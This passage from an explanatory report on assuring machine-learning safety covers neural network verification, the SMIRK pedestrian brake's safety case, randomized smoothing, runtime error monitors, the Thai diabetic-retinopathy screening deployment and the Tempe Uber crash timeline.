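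Designers can also combine a proof with a fallback. Pagetti (2023) describes a design in which a safety net takes over where the networks do not reproduce the table well. This would limit the harm from compression errors, but the table would then need its own closed-loop analysis.

### How large a network can researchers verify?

Newer tools can handle larger networks than Reluplex could, often by calculating bounds instead of exact values. In the two-node example, each node's output lies between 0 and 1 when x is between −1 and 1, so a quick calculation shows only that y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove that y never exceeds 1. If the tool divides the range at x = 0 and recalculates the bounds for each half, it gets the exact limit of 1. Graphics processors can do many such calculations at once, but the number of divisions can still become unmanageable.

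*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) compares seven tools on 25 sets of problems. The problems still included the ACAS Xu networks, eight years after Reluplex. Another set used VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, roughly 10,000 times as many as one ACAS Xu network. A typical problem covers only small changes to one image and has a time limit, so the inclusion of a large network does not show that tools can prove everything about it. One team used a statistical method that handles large networks better but gives only probabilistic guarantees. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that network verification "remains an open problem". *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the Reluplex approach to convolutional networks, the usual type for images, and still cites the ACAS Xu results as a sign of the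 approach's potential.

Closed-loop proofs remain harder to scale. Bak and Tran's method only has to run the network, so it works for a network of any size, but the network must have few inputs. The method can list the combinations of five rounded numbers, but a camera image has too many pixels for this. A closed-loop proof for a camera-based system would also need a mathematical description of every image the camera could produce in each state, including in different weather and light.

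## A pedestrian emergency brake that rejects unfamiliar images

When a closed-loop proof isn't feasible, as with a camera-based brake, engineers can have the system check each image while the car is moving and use a fallback when the check fails. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues built such an emergency brake, called SMIRK, and published the full safety case for its learned component in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. SMIRK is designed to brake for pedestrians on country roads. It runs only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against ever using it in a real vehicle.

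### From the radar to the brake

SMIRK's radar tracks objects ahead of the car and estimates the time to collision, assuming the car and the object keep their current speed and direction. If that time is below four seconds, the latest camera image goes to a detector, a small version of the YOLO network with about 7.5 million parameters. If the detector marks a pedestrian, a second network checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data. A few fixed rules then exclude impossible cases, such as a flying pedestrian. If the image passes every check, the car brakes as hard as it can.

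The second network is an autoencoder. It compresses a picture to about a thirtieth of its size and then tries to reconstruct it. Because it learned to do this on the training images, it should reconstruct similar pictures well and unfamiliar ones badly. The measure is the mean squared difference between the original pixels x and the reconstructed pixels x̂:

error = average over all pixels j of (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)².

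SMIRK rejects the picture if the autoencoder's reconstruction error is above 0.004. The developers first gave the autoencoder the whole camera image, which worked fairly well for large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog. But an odd object fills only a small part of the image and hardly changes the average error, so they now use only the area around the detected object. The check is unreliable at close range, so SMIRK skips it for objects less than 10 metres away. An object that fails the check once remains rejected for the rest of the encounter.

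The car therefore brakes only if the radar, the detector, the autoencoder and the rules all indicate that it should. The autoencoder can cancel braking but can't start it, so using it to prevent false braking risks failing to brake for more pedestrians. When it rejects an image, the car keeps going and the driver remains in control, which offers little protection if the driver isn't watching the road, as in the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona.

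### What SMIRK has to achieve

The main safety requirement is that SMIRK brakes if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Borg and colleagues derived two hazards from it. The first is that SMIRK misses a pedestrian, which is very likely to be fatal, although the driver can still brake. The second is that SMIRK brakes for something else, which they call ghost braking. This can also be fatal, and the driver cannot counteract it.

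The obvious danger of ghost braking is that a following car will hit the braking car from behind. But the safety case covers only roads without other traffic, so ghost braking should do much less harm there than its rating suggests. The other conditions are also easy: clear daylight, a clean camera, a top speed of 70 km/h and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright.

The simulator offered eight human figures. The developers trained the networks on three of them (a man in casual clothes, a man in a suit and a woman in business-casual clothes) and used cylinders as examples of other objects. For the final test of about 209,000 images, engineers who had not worked on the model used human figures and shapes that were new to it: a woman in business clothes, a boy, a male construction worker, cubes and pyramids.

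| Measure | Requirement | Detector alone | With the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone produced too many false positives, and adding the autoencoder solved that problem. Borg and colleagues conclude that the combination meets every requirement, but the last row is doubtful. Their written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1 per cent of sequences, whereas their results use a limit of 3 per cent. SMIRK's rate was 2.3 per cent, which is within the limit used in the results but above the written one.

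### The construction worker

Within 80 metres, the autoencoder cut false positives from 330 to 23 but raised the number of missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972, which is nine additional misses for every false positive removed. All the additional misses were within 50 metres. In the developers' own earlier test, the autoencoder had removed 431 false positives and added only 20 misses.

The pedestrians in the two tests wore different clothes. Of the 2,762 additional misses in the final test, 2,546 were of the construction worker. The detector alone had missed him in 54 of about 69,000 images. The autoencoder rejected him, probably because nobody in the training data was dressed like that. Each pedestrian went through the same scenarios, so about a third of the images within 50 metres should show him, which puts his miss rate at that distance above 8 per cent. The limit is 7 per cent, and a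 separate robustness requirement is that SMIRK must recognise pedestrians whatever they look like. SMIRK met the limits for children within 80 metres, although Borg and colleagues singled them out as the most difficult group.

The mix of test images makes this trade-off look worse than it might be on a road. All but 1,000 of the images show the three human figures, and the rest show cubes or pyramids. The detector mistook the shape for a pedestrian in 456 of those 1,000, and the autoencoder corrected every one. If half of the images had shown such shapes, the autoencoder would have prevented about 23 false positives per 100 images and added fewer than one miss. The mix also makes the requirement on false positives per image less meaningful, because the detector's result depends on how many non-pedestrians the testers happened to include. Real roads have bins, deer and signposts instead of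 pyramids, and Borg and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated data contain little variety of this kind.

The additional misses also matter less at higher speeds. A car approaching a standing pedestrian at more than 45 km/h reaches the four-second limit when it is over 50 metres away, and at that distance the autoencoder rejected no additional pedestrians. They matter more when the car is slow or someone steps out late.

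The team also ran SMIRK through 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians and 13 with shapes, then repeated all 38 with small random changes. SMIRK started braking for every pedestrian and for none of the shapes. With only 26 shape runs, this result does not rule out a true ghost-braking rate of up to about 11 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

Two of the 25 unmodified encounters with pedestrians ended in a collision. In one, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards the car, which was travelling at 16.00 metres per second and hit the pedestrian at 15.99. In the other, braking reduced the speed from 11 to 3.1 metres per second. Both runs passed the test, which required SMIRK only to start braking.

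### AMLAS, stage by stage

The safety case follows AMLAS, a method that Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues developed at the University of York and described in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021). The method has six stages, each ending in an argument with its own evidence. For SMIRK, the evidence came to 34 documents, data sets and other items.

| Stage | What the developers have to argue | Example from SMIRK |
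|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Which system safety requirements depend on the learned component | Finding pedestrians and rejecting other objects |
| 2. Requirements | That measurable targets for the model express those requirements correctly | At most 7% of pedestrians missed within 50 m |
| 3. Data | That the data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate | 4,928 scenarios with people and 100 with shapes |
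| 4. Learning | That the choice of model and settings is sound, and the model passes the developers' own tests | A small YOLO network, for speed |
| 5. Verification | That the model passes independent tests on unused data | The test with the boy and the construction worker |
| 6. Deployment | That the component works in the whole system, which responds acceptably to its errors | The simulated encounters, and leaving control to the driver after a rejection |

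The process is iterative, so developers can return to the data or the requirements after a failed test in stage 5. It starts from the system's hazards, which addresses Kästner's complaint that teams improve models without looking more broadly at what could go wrong. In stage 1, however, developers assume that an earlier hazard analysis gave the component the right requirements. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes that the safety requirements in AMLAS always concern the model's performance and robustness. They don't cover whether a driver would notice in time that SMIRK is not going to brake, so other parts of a car's safety case would have to address that.

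Borg and colleagues argue only that the pedestrian-recognition component meets its safety requirements under the stated conditions. They exclude deliberate attacks, other driver-assistance systems in the same car, and people sitting or lying on the road. They gave every simulated pedestrian the same radar signature and warn that more realistic signatures could have changed the results. One of their main findings is that the safety case is long even for such easy conditions.

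### Using robustness as a switch

SMIRK's autoencoder tests whether an image is familiar. A system could also test whether the model's answer is stable. *Safety* describes a system that would check, during operation, whether all inputs close to the current one give the same output. If they do, the system would rely on the prediction. Otherwise, it would turn to a backup component or a person.

A widely used way to do this is randomized smoothing, for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved an exact guarantee. Take an ordinary classifier f and an image x. Make many copies of the image, add different random noise to each, run f on all of them and take the majority answer. In symbols, the smoothed classifier is

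g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + noise) = c) is highest.

The noise at each pixel follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the majority is not clear enough, the method abstains, and the system can switch to its fallback.

Suppose f gives the most common answer with probability p_A and the second most common with probability p_B. Then g gives the same answer for every image within Euclidean distance R of x, where

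R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With only two classes, the formula simplifies to R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A). For σ = 0.25, a 90 per cent majority gives a radius of 0.32 and a 99 per cent majority gives 0.58.

The proof uses the worst classifier that would still produce the observed majority. With two classes, its boundary is flat and at right angles to the attacker's change. Moving the image a distance d towards the boundary lowers the majority answer's probability from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ). The majority answer cannot change while d is less than σ Φ⁻¹(p_A), because this probability stays above one half. The argument makes no assumptions about f, so it works for networks much too large for Reluplex.

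Cohen and colleagues' method has to estimate p_A by running the model many times. With 100 runs and two competing answers, the winner needs at least 67 votes for the method to accept it at their strict confidence level. With 10,000 runs, about 52 per cent of the votes is enough. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the method abstained on 12 per cent of images with 100 runs, 4 per cent with 1,000 and 1 per cent with 10,000.

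A large certified radius needs even more runs. If all 100 runs agree, the radius is 1.5σ, and if all 100,000 agree, it is still only about 4σ. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 runs, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet image, long enough for a car at SMIRK's top speed to travel about 2 kilometres. The majority vote with 100 runs took 0.15 seconds, in which the car would travel about 3 metres, so a moving car could use the vote but not the full certificate.

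Researchers have tried to reduce this computation. *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* (2024) proposes a way to find the radius with a hundredth of the usual 10,000 to 100,000 runs. *RRISE* (2026) trains a second network to predict the result of the vote, then calibrates its predictions once so that the certified radius is correct with high probability. This kind of calibration normally assumes that later images resemble the calibration images, so the guarantee is weakest after a distribution shift.

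The certificates also cover only very small changes. The best classifier at radius 0.5 gave correct, certified answers for 49 per cent of images and was 67 per cent accurate on undisturbed images. For the best classifier at radius 3, these figures were 12 and 44 per cent. On an ImageNet picture of standard size, a radius of 0.5 allows uniform dimming by about a third of one brightness step on a scale of 255, which is far less than the dimming at dusk.

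An attacker can also make the method abstain repeatedly with a small change that splits the vote almost evenly, even if the change cannot alter the answer. This would make the pavement robot stop repeatedly. In a system like SMIRK, where the fallback is not to brake, it would prevent emergency braking. As with any test of stability, a unanimous vote can still be wrong.

### Missed failures and needless fallbacks

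Any such check needs a threshold. As an invented example, suppose a detector makes 10,000 decisions, of which 200 are wrong. With a lenient threshold, a monitor (a component that checks the model during operation) catches half of the wrong decisions and rejects 2 per cent of the right ones. With a strict threshold, it catches 90 per cent of the wrong decisions but rejects 20 per cent of the right ones.

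| Monitor | Wrong decisions accepted | Wrong decisions caught | Needless fallbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Lenient | 100 | 100 | 196 |
| Strict | 20 | 180 | 1,960 |

The best choice depends on how harmful a fallback is compared with an undetected error. The lenient monitor prevents 100 errors but causes 296 fallbacks, so it is worth having if an undetected error is at least three times as harmful as a fallback. The strict one prevents another 80 errors but adds 1,844 fallbacks, so it is better only if an undetected error is at least about 23 times as harmful.

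The strict setting looks right for the grocery robot, because hitting someone is far more than 23 times as bad as stopping. With that setting, though, the robot would stop in more than a fifth of its encounters, and its operators would soon be tempted to turn the monitor off. The ratio between the two harms is much lower for an aircraft with no simple safe state to fall back on. The comparison is unusual for SMIRK because a needless fallback means the system doesn't brake for a real pedestrian, leaving the driver to do so.

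Some designs avoid a hard switch. *ATOM-CBF* (2025) proposes a safety margin that grows as the perception system becomes more uncertain, so a robot keeps more distance from obstacles instead of stopping. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) seeks a corrected controller that interferes as little as possible, because a car that always brakes would satisfy a requirement for safety alone. The paper acknowledges that interference is hard to measure.

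### Unfamiliar images and wrong answers

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a monitor should reject a model's wrong answers, whereas checks like SMIRK's reject unfamiliar inputs. A model can be right about an image unlike its training data, in which case the monitor causes a needless fallback, as in the construction worker example. The model can also be wrong about an ordinary image, which the monitor accepts.

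The researchers measured the second problem by simulating a perfect detector of unfamiliar images, which was possible because they knew where each image came from. They used two networks and 27 combinations of familiar and unfamiliar images. Some unfamiliar images showed kinds of object the network had not been trained to recognise. Others were brighter, blurred or coarsely pixelated versions of ordinary images, and the rest were adversarial examples. The perfect detector should have done best on the new kinds of object, because the network is always wrong about them. Even then, it let through more than 7 per cent of the network's errors in most cases, because those errors were on familiar images. It did worse on the altered images and the adversarial examples.

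An example from Guérin and colleagues shows both problems. A network correctly classified 93.7 per cent of ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 80.4 per cent of moderately brightened ones. If it receives 5,000 of each and a monitor rejects exactly the brightened ones, the monitor catches 980 errors but misses the 315 on ordinary images and discards 4,020 correct answers. There is also no objective way to decide whether moderately brightened images count as unfamiliar, which they consider a further weakness of the concept.

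They conclude that researchers should judge a monitor by the errors it catches, and found that doing so changes which monitor looks best. Familiarity can still be a useful signal, and most existing methods need no modification for the new test. One easy improvement is to fit the monitor only on training images that the model gets right. For one method, this raised the share of errors caught from 75 to 77 per cent, with almost no loss of precision.

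Recent work on aircraft that use cameras to land also makes this distinction. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) calls the detection of unfamiliar inputs "at best, a rough proxy" for detecting errors. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) reports that guidance from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, distinguishes between monitoring a model's input, its output and its internal representation of the situation. The paper proposes monitoring the internal representation and discarding a prediction if the internal features the model normally relies on are absent.

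When a detector misses an object, the error is especially hard to catch. *TRIM* (2026) points out that the detector may output nothing for the object, so there is no low confidence score to trigger a warning. SMIRK has the same gap because its autoencoder runs only after the detector has marked a pedestrian.

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, trained a monitor directly on a detector's misses. It compares the detector's internal features with a description of the same image from DINO, a general-purpose vision network. Two encoders turn these into lists of 64 numbers, a and b, and the monitor calculates the cosine of the angle between them:

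s = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

Training makes the angle small for images in which the detector found everyone and large for images in which it missed someone. Two random lists of this length are almost always nearly at right angles to each other, so an image that neither network handles well should trigger a warning by default.

The detector found 64.3 per cent of the people in ordinary photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues then let different monitors reject images, with each allowed 5 per cent false alarms, and measured the share of people the detector found in the remaining images. Three monitors that detect unfamiliar images raised the figure only to between 65.1 and 65.5 per cent. The new monitor raised it to 84.5 per cent, which strongly supports Guérin's argument.

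Part of that gain may come from rejecting images of crowds. An image counts as unsafe if the detector misses even one person in it, so images with many people are the most likely to be unsafe. The figure excludes people in rejected images, but a real system would still have to avoid hitting them.

The advantage also nearly disappeared under distribution shift. On cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade figures, tattoos and bad-weather photographs, the new monitor averaged 34.2 per cent, against 32.8 for the best detector of unfamiliar images. On sketches, the new monitor was worse, at 29.5 against 34.1 per cent. A monitor that learns from a detector's past mistakes evidently recognises similar mistakes much better than new ones. The new monitor led by only 71.4 to 68.3 per cent on bad-weather photographs, which matter most for a car.

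### Robustness in standards and law

The older safety standard for cars, ISO 26262, covers hazards caused by malfunctions. ISO 21448 covers hazards that remain when every part works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation. For example, a working detector may be unable to recognise a pedestrian against low sun. Under ISO 21448, poor robustness is one cause of such hazards, but deliberate attacks are out of scope. Developers have to reduce the risk from known dangerous scenarios, search for unknown ones and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Borg and colleagues applied a draft of the standard, and the final version was published in 2022.

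ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for AI in road vehicles. It treats robustness as one of several properties of a learned component that can affect safety. Much like AMLAS, it calls for developers to support their safety claims with a structured argument.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure. It uses "robust" more broadly than machine-learning researchers do. A system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which developers may achieve through redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans. Under this definition, a speed limit or an automatic stop can make a system more robust even if its model stays the same. Kästner would call such measures safety mechanisms and reserve "robustness" for the model.

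These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Even then, Article 15 will not apply directly to cars, because the Act leaves them to the EU's vehicle-approval rules. Lawmakers must take Article 15's requirements into account when they revise those rules, and a production version of SMIRK would have to meet whatever they adopt.

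## Eye screening in clinics where the fallback is people

When SMIRK rejects an image, the driver is already in the car and can brake. In the Thai clinics that tried Google's eye-screening system, the fallback for a rejected image was a visit to a specialist at another clinic on another day, so the rejection protected patients only if they made the second trip.

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes does to the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The vessels leak or become blocked, and the patient can go blind. Early treatment can prevent this, so health services try to photograph the retinas of people with diabetes regularly. Thailand aims to screen 60 per cent of its people with diabetes each year. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), the country has about 4.5 million people with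 diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists. To meet the goal by themselves, the specialists would each have to assess 13,500 people a year.

Google's model grades diabetic retinopathy from a photograph of the retina, and patients at or above a chosen grade go to a specialist. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) compared the model with human graders on images from the national screening programme, before the clinics used the model. The model detected 96.8 per cent of diseased cases (its sensitivity), against 73.4 per cent for the graders. It correctly cleared 95.6 per cent of healthy cases (its specificity), against 98.0 per cent for the graders.

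These figures cover only gradable images. About 15 per cent of the images in the collection (4,595 of 29,943) were not gradable, and the comparison doesn't show what should happen to the patients whose images could not be graded.

### Refused images in eleven clinics

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, studied what happened when nurses used the system with patients. Over eight months, they regularly visited 11 clinics in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai to interview nurses and watch them screen patients. A separate study measured the system's accuracy at the same time.

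Before the system arrived, a nurse photographed the eyes, made a first assessment and sent the images to an ophthalmologist. Nurses emailed normal-looking images in batches covering several weeks, and Beede and colleagues report that the answers usually came back one to two weeks later. Some nurses sent abnormal-looking images by instant message and typically waited days for a reply. MIT Technology Review reports that the whole process could take up to 10 weeks, which is plausible if it includes the wait for a batch to be sent. The new system could in principle give a result in under 10 minutes.

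The system rejected more than a fifth of the images. The developers had set a quality threshold because blur or a dark area can hide the features that a diagnosis depends on. The nurses often worked in poor light and photographed dozens of patients an hour. Cameras in the Thai programme also varied, from 2 to 18 megapixels, according to *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras*.

The share of patients affected by refusals may have been higher than the share of images refused. If a nurse takes one image of each eye and the system refuses 20 per cent of images, between 20 and 36 per cent of patients have at least one refusal. The lower figure applies if poor images always come in pairs, and the higher one if refusals for the two eyes are independent.

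At first, the study's rules sent every patient with an ungradable image to an ophthalmologist. This was a serious burden for patients who had no car or could not easily take another day off work. Nurses were frustrated when they saw no disease in an ungradable image and thought the referral unnecessary, and they sometimes spent time retaking or editing images. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reports that concern about the time, cost and travel of a referral led some nurses to discourage patients from taking part in the study at all. Any patients who stayed out for this reason would be missing from both the accuracy figures and the count of ungradable images.

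Slow internet connections also delayed screening. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload. Uploading two images per patient, one after another, would limit a clinic to 20 to 30 patients an hour. One nurse told the researchers that her clinic had screened only 10 patients in the first two hours, so uploading was probably not the only delay.

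*AI in the "Real World"* (2020) blames the refusals on training with high-quality images, and the wider failure on a poor understanding of how the clinics worked. The first explanation describes a distribution shift, and a model that could correctly grade dim or slightly blurred images would have helped. But the model was meeting its specification when it refused such images, and the harm came from what the clinics then had to do.

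### The cost of a more reliable answer

Refusing to grade poor images can improve a model's measured reliability without helping patients. In an invented example, 800 patients have clear images and 200 have poor ones. Sight-threatening disease affects 80 people in the first group and 40 in the second. The model finds 95 per cent of the disease in clear images and would find 70 per cent in poor ones if it had to grade them. After a positive result, 80 per cent of patients go to the specialist, but only half go after a refusal.

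| Policy | Sensitivity of the answers given | People with disease who reach a specialist | People without it sent on because of a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer every image | 87% | 83 of 120 | 0 |
| Refuse poor images, half attend | 95% | 81 of 120 | 160 |
| Refuse poor images, 80% attend | 95% | 93 of 120 | 160 |
| Retake first, then refuse; half attend | 95% | 86 of 120 | 80 |

Refusing poor images raises the model's sensitivity from 87 to 95 per cent, but two fewer people with the disease reach a specialist. Twenty people with the disease are refused a result and never see the specialist, yet none of them counts as a mistake by the model. Refusals would clearly help if 80 per cent of the people refused attended. With these figures, the break-even point is 56 per cent, and testing the model cannot show how many people will attend.

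The last row assumes that a second attempt during the same visit makes half of the poor images readable. This is realistic if the clinic can widen the pupils with eye drops. In *Diagnostic test accuracy of diabetic retinopathy screening by physician graders*, which used a hand-held camera and human graders, widening the pupils reduced the share of patients with an ungradable eye from 31.0 to 11.4 per cent. The drops take time to work, though, so they are awkward to use when a nurse has many patients waiting.

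The example assumes that patients with poor images have twice the disease rate of the others, because refusals are not random. *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* cites a finding that half of the patients with ungradable images have some significant eye disease. In poorer countries, a common cause of ungradable images is cataract, a clouding of the lens that blocks the camera's view. *Impact of targeted diabetic retinopathy training for graders in Vietnam* recommends referring such patients for examination. Refusing to grade their images and referring them is the right decision, even when the model is very robust.

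### The case for the system

Without the system, patients would also have faced delays and missed disease. Human readers also find many images ungradable. In the American screening programme behind the study of reader variability, readers judged between 3 and 27 per cent of images ungradable, depending on the reader. About 15 per cent of the earlier Thai images were ungradable, so perhaps only a quarter to a third of the system's refusals were additional to those human readers would have made. This is a rough estimate, because the two sets of images came from different clinics and periods.

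Patients whose images passed got their results in minutes, and nurses could refer those with disease straight away. In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020), Beede writes that the system could give nurses confidence in identifying a positive case. She told MIT Technology Review about a nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own and was "unstoppable" with the tool.

The researchers also changed the fallback during the study. They had eye specialists review each ungradable image and the patient's medical records before any referral, instead of referring every such patient automatically. This removed some unnecessary trips without changing the model. The reviews take specialists' time, but reading only the refused images would still mean nearly four fifths fewer images than reading them all.

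Under the original rule, a patient with a borderline image could be worse off than before the system was introduced, when an ophthalmologist might have managed to read the image remotely. The new rule put that patient roughly back in the old position, while most others got a much faster result. This is a good argument for deploying the system, provided that specialists keep up with the images it refuses.

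### Accuracy in routine screening

Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, tested the system at nine primary care sites in the national programme between December 2018 and March 2020. In this prospective study, the researchers enrolled patients first and then followed their results. They analysed 7,651 patients. The system gave its recommendation during the visit, and regional retina specialists also read every image as a safety measure. A separate panel of specialists decided the correct answers.

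| Sight-threatening disease | System | Specialists who checked the images |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| Specificity | 95.4% | 95.5% |
| Share of positive results that were correct | 79.2% | 75.6% |

If the system and the specialists were equally sensitive, a gap of this size would arise by chance in about 1 study in 40. The system's sensitivity was lower than the 96.8 per cent in the 2019 comparison, but that study used a lower threshold for disease, so the difference doesn't measure a loss of accuracy in the clinic. The researchers excluded people with known advanced retinopathy and people whose eyes the staff could not photograph at all. Google helped to fund the study.

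The clinics referred 2,412 patients, or 31.5 per cent, because they had retinopathy or swelling at the centre of the retina, poor eyesight, or ungradable images. The total does not show how many referrals were due to ungradable images alone. If Thailand screened 2.7 million people a year and referred the same share, about 850,000 would need an appointment. That is more than 4,000 for each retinal specialist, although general ophthalmologists could see many of them.

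Yuan and Lee make a similar objection in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy* (2022), their comment on the study. They accept that the system is accurate, but call better attendance and more efficient use of staff "implied but unproven". Patients might not be able to get specialist care even if screening finds their disease. They also point out that the programme's usual graders are not retina specialists, so the same arrangement could perform differently with them.

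### When the reviewer follows the model

The specialists in the 2022 study acted as a second detector, so the calculation for the pavement robot applies to them too. Suppose a clinic refers every patient whom either the system or the specialist flags. The system misses 8.6 per cent of sight-threatening cases and the specialist misses 15.2 per cent. If their misses are independent, both miss only 1.3 per cent of these cases. If the specialist always accepts the system's answer, the joint miss rate is 8.6 per cent, the same as for the system alone. Even with a conscientious reviewer, the real figure would fall between the two because blurred images can be hard for both.

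Each reviewer can sensibly make a habit of following the model. The graders in the 2019 comparison detected 73.4 per cent of cases, and they would have found many more by copying the model. But their review would then no longer catch the model's mistakes.

Average accuracy can hide this loss. Suppose a model classifies 950 of 1,000 images correctly, and a doctor working alone classifies 85 per cent correctly, whether or not the model is right. If the doctor accepts all of the model's advice, the number of correct readings rises from 850 to 950. But on the 50 images that the model gets wrong, the number falls from about 42 to zero.

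An experiment on over-reliance has to report results separately for the images where the model's advice was wrong. *Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading* describes a suitable starting point. Nine ophthalmologists each read 1,804 images in a study of how a model's predictions, and maps explaining them, affected their grading. Three retina specialists supplied the reference answers, which can be used to identify the images with wrong advice.

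The Thai interviews suggest how a model's answer could gain authority in a clinic. Several nurses told Beede and colleagues that doctors dismissed their readings, and hoped the system's results would prove them right. "They don't believe us," one said. This support helps when the nurse and the system are both correct, but a nurse whom the doctors already doubt will find it harder to object when the system wrongly clears a patient. Nurses also had no say under the original rule on refused images, which required a patient to travel even if the nurse thought the eye was healthy.

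Michael Abramoff, an eye doctor who runs a company with a competing system, told MIT Technology Review that doctors disagree all the time and that an AI system has to fit into a process where people discuss uncertainty. Reviewers can preserve disagreement simply by recording their own reading before they see the model's. This takes longer than approving a result on a screen, so a clinic that bought the system to save time has a reason to skip it.

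### Screening at scale in 2025 and 2026

Google now licenses the model to local companies. Google's *How AI is making eyesight-saving care more accessible in resource-constrained settings* names three partners in India and Thailand that aim to provide 6 million screenings over ten years at no cost to patients. *Google and Perceptra partner for 1 million AI screenings* (Wang, 2025) gives a target of about 1 million for Thailand. That is about 100,000 a year, or less than 4 per cent of the 2.7 million annual screenings the national goal implied in 2020.

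Use of the model is growing, however. It had supported more than 600,000 screenings worldwide by February 2025. In March 2026, *Google Research at The Check Up* (Hassidim and Chou, 2026) reported more than a million screenings across India, Thailand and Australia, with results in as little as two minutes. These totals don't show how many refusals or return visits there were, or how many patients were treated.

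Independent evidence on routine use is harder to find. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Yin and colleagues (2025) evaluated Google's system after its deployment at Aravind Eye Hospital, using about 1 per cent of the photographs. They noted that little data on performance after deployment had been published. Several of the researchers had also worked on Google's Thai studies.

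Some evidence now supports the claim that faster results improve attendance, which Yuan and Lee considered unproven. *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026), from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, reports that people who received AI-supported screening were almost twice as likely to attend specialist follow-up as those in the comparison group. Attendance could still be lower after a refusal, because the patient goes home without a diagnosis.

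## What a better classifier would have changed in the Tempe crash

When an image was refused in the Thai clinics, the fallback was an appointment on another day, but in Uber's self-driving test cars it was an operator in the driver's seat who might have a second or two to react. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these cars, a modified Volvo SUV, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, but its software never labelled her as a pedestrian.

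The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents to find their causes, without assigning blame. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives enough detail to consider how changing just one contributing factor might have affected the crash.

### The last 5.6 seconds

The SUV was travelling at about 44 mph in the right-hand lane. Herzberg was crossing from the left, where there was no crosswalk.

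| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
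| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around Herzberg, but by 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible. (Fortune (2018) gives 1.3 seconds, a preliminary figure that the final report replaced.) The software then held back any emergency action for one second. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the SUV hit her at 39 mph.

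The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its label. For example, the goal of a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was normally to travel along that lane. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. Without them, it usually predicted that Herzberg would stay where she was. When a label lasted long enough for the software to collect a few new positions, it predicted that she would travel along the left lane.

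The pedestrian was about 10 feet from the median when the radar first detected her and, judging by the lane widths, about 40 feet from it when the SUV hit her. She covered those 30 feet or so in 5.6 seconds, a brisk walking pace. A straight line through her first few positions would have led into the SUV's lane, regardless of how the system classified her.

### A correct and steady label

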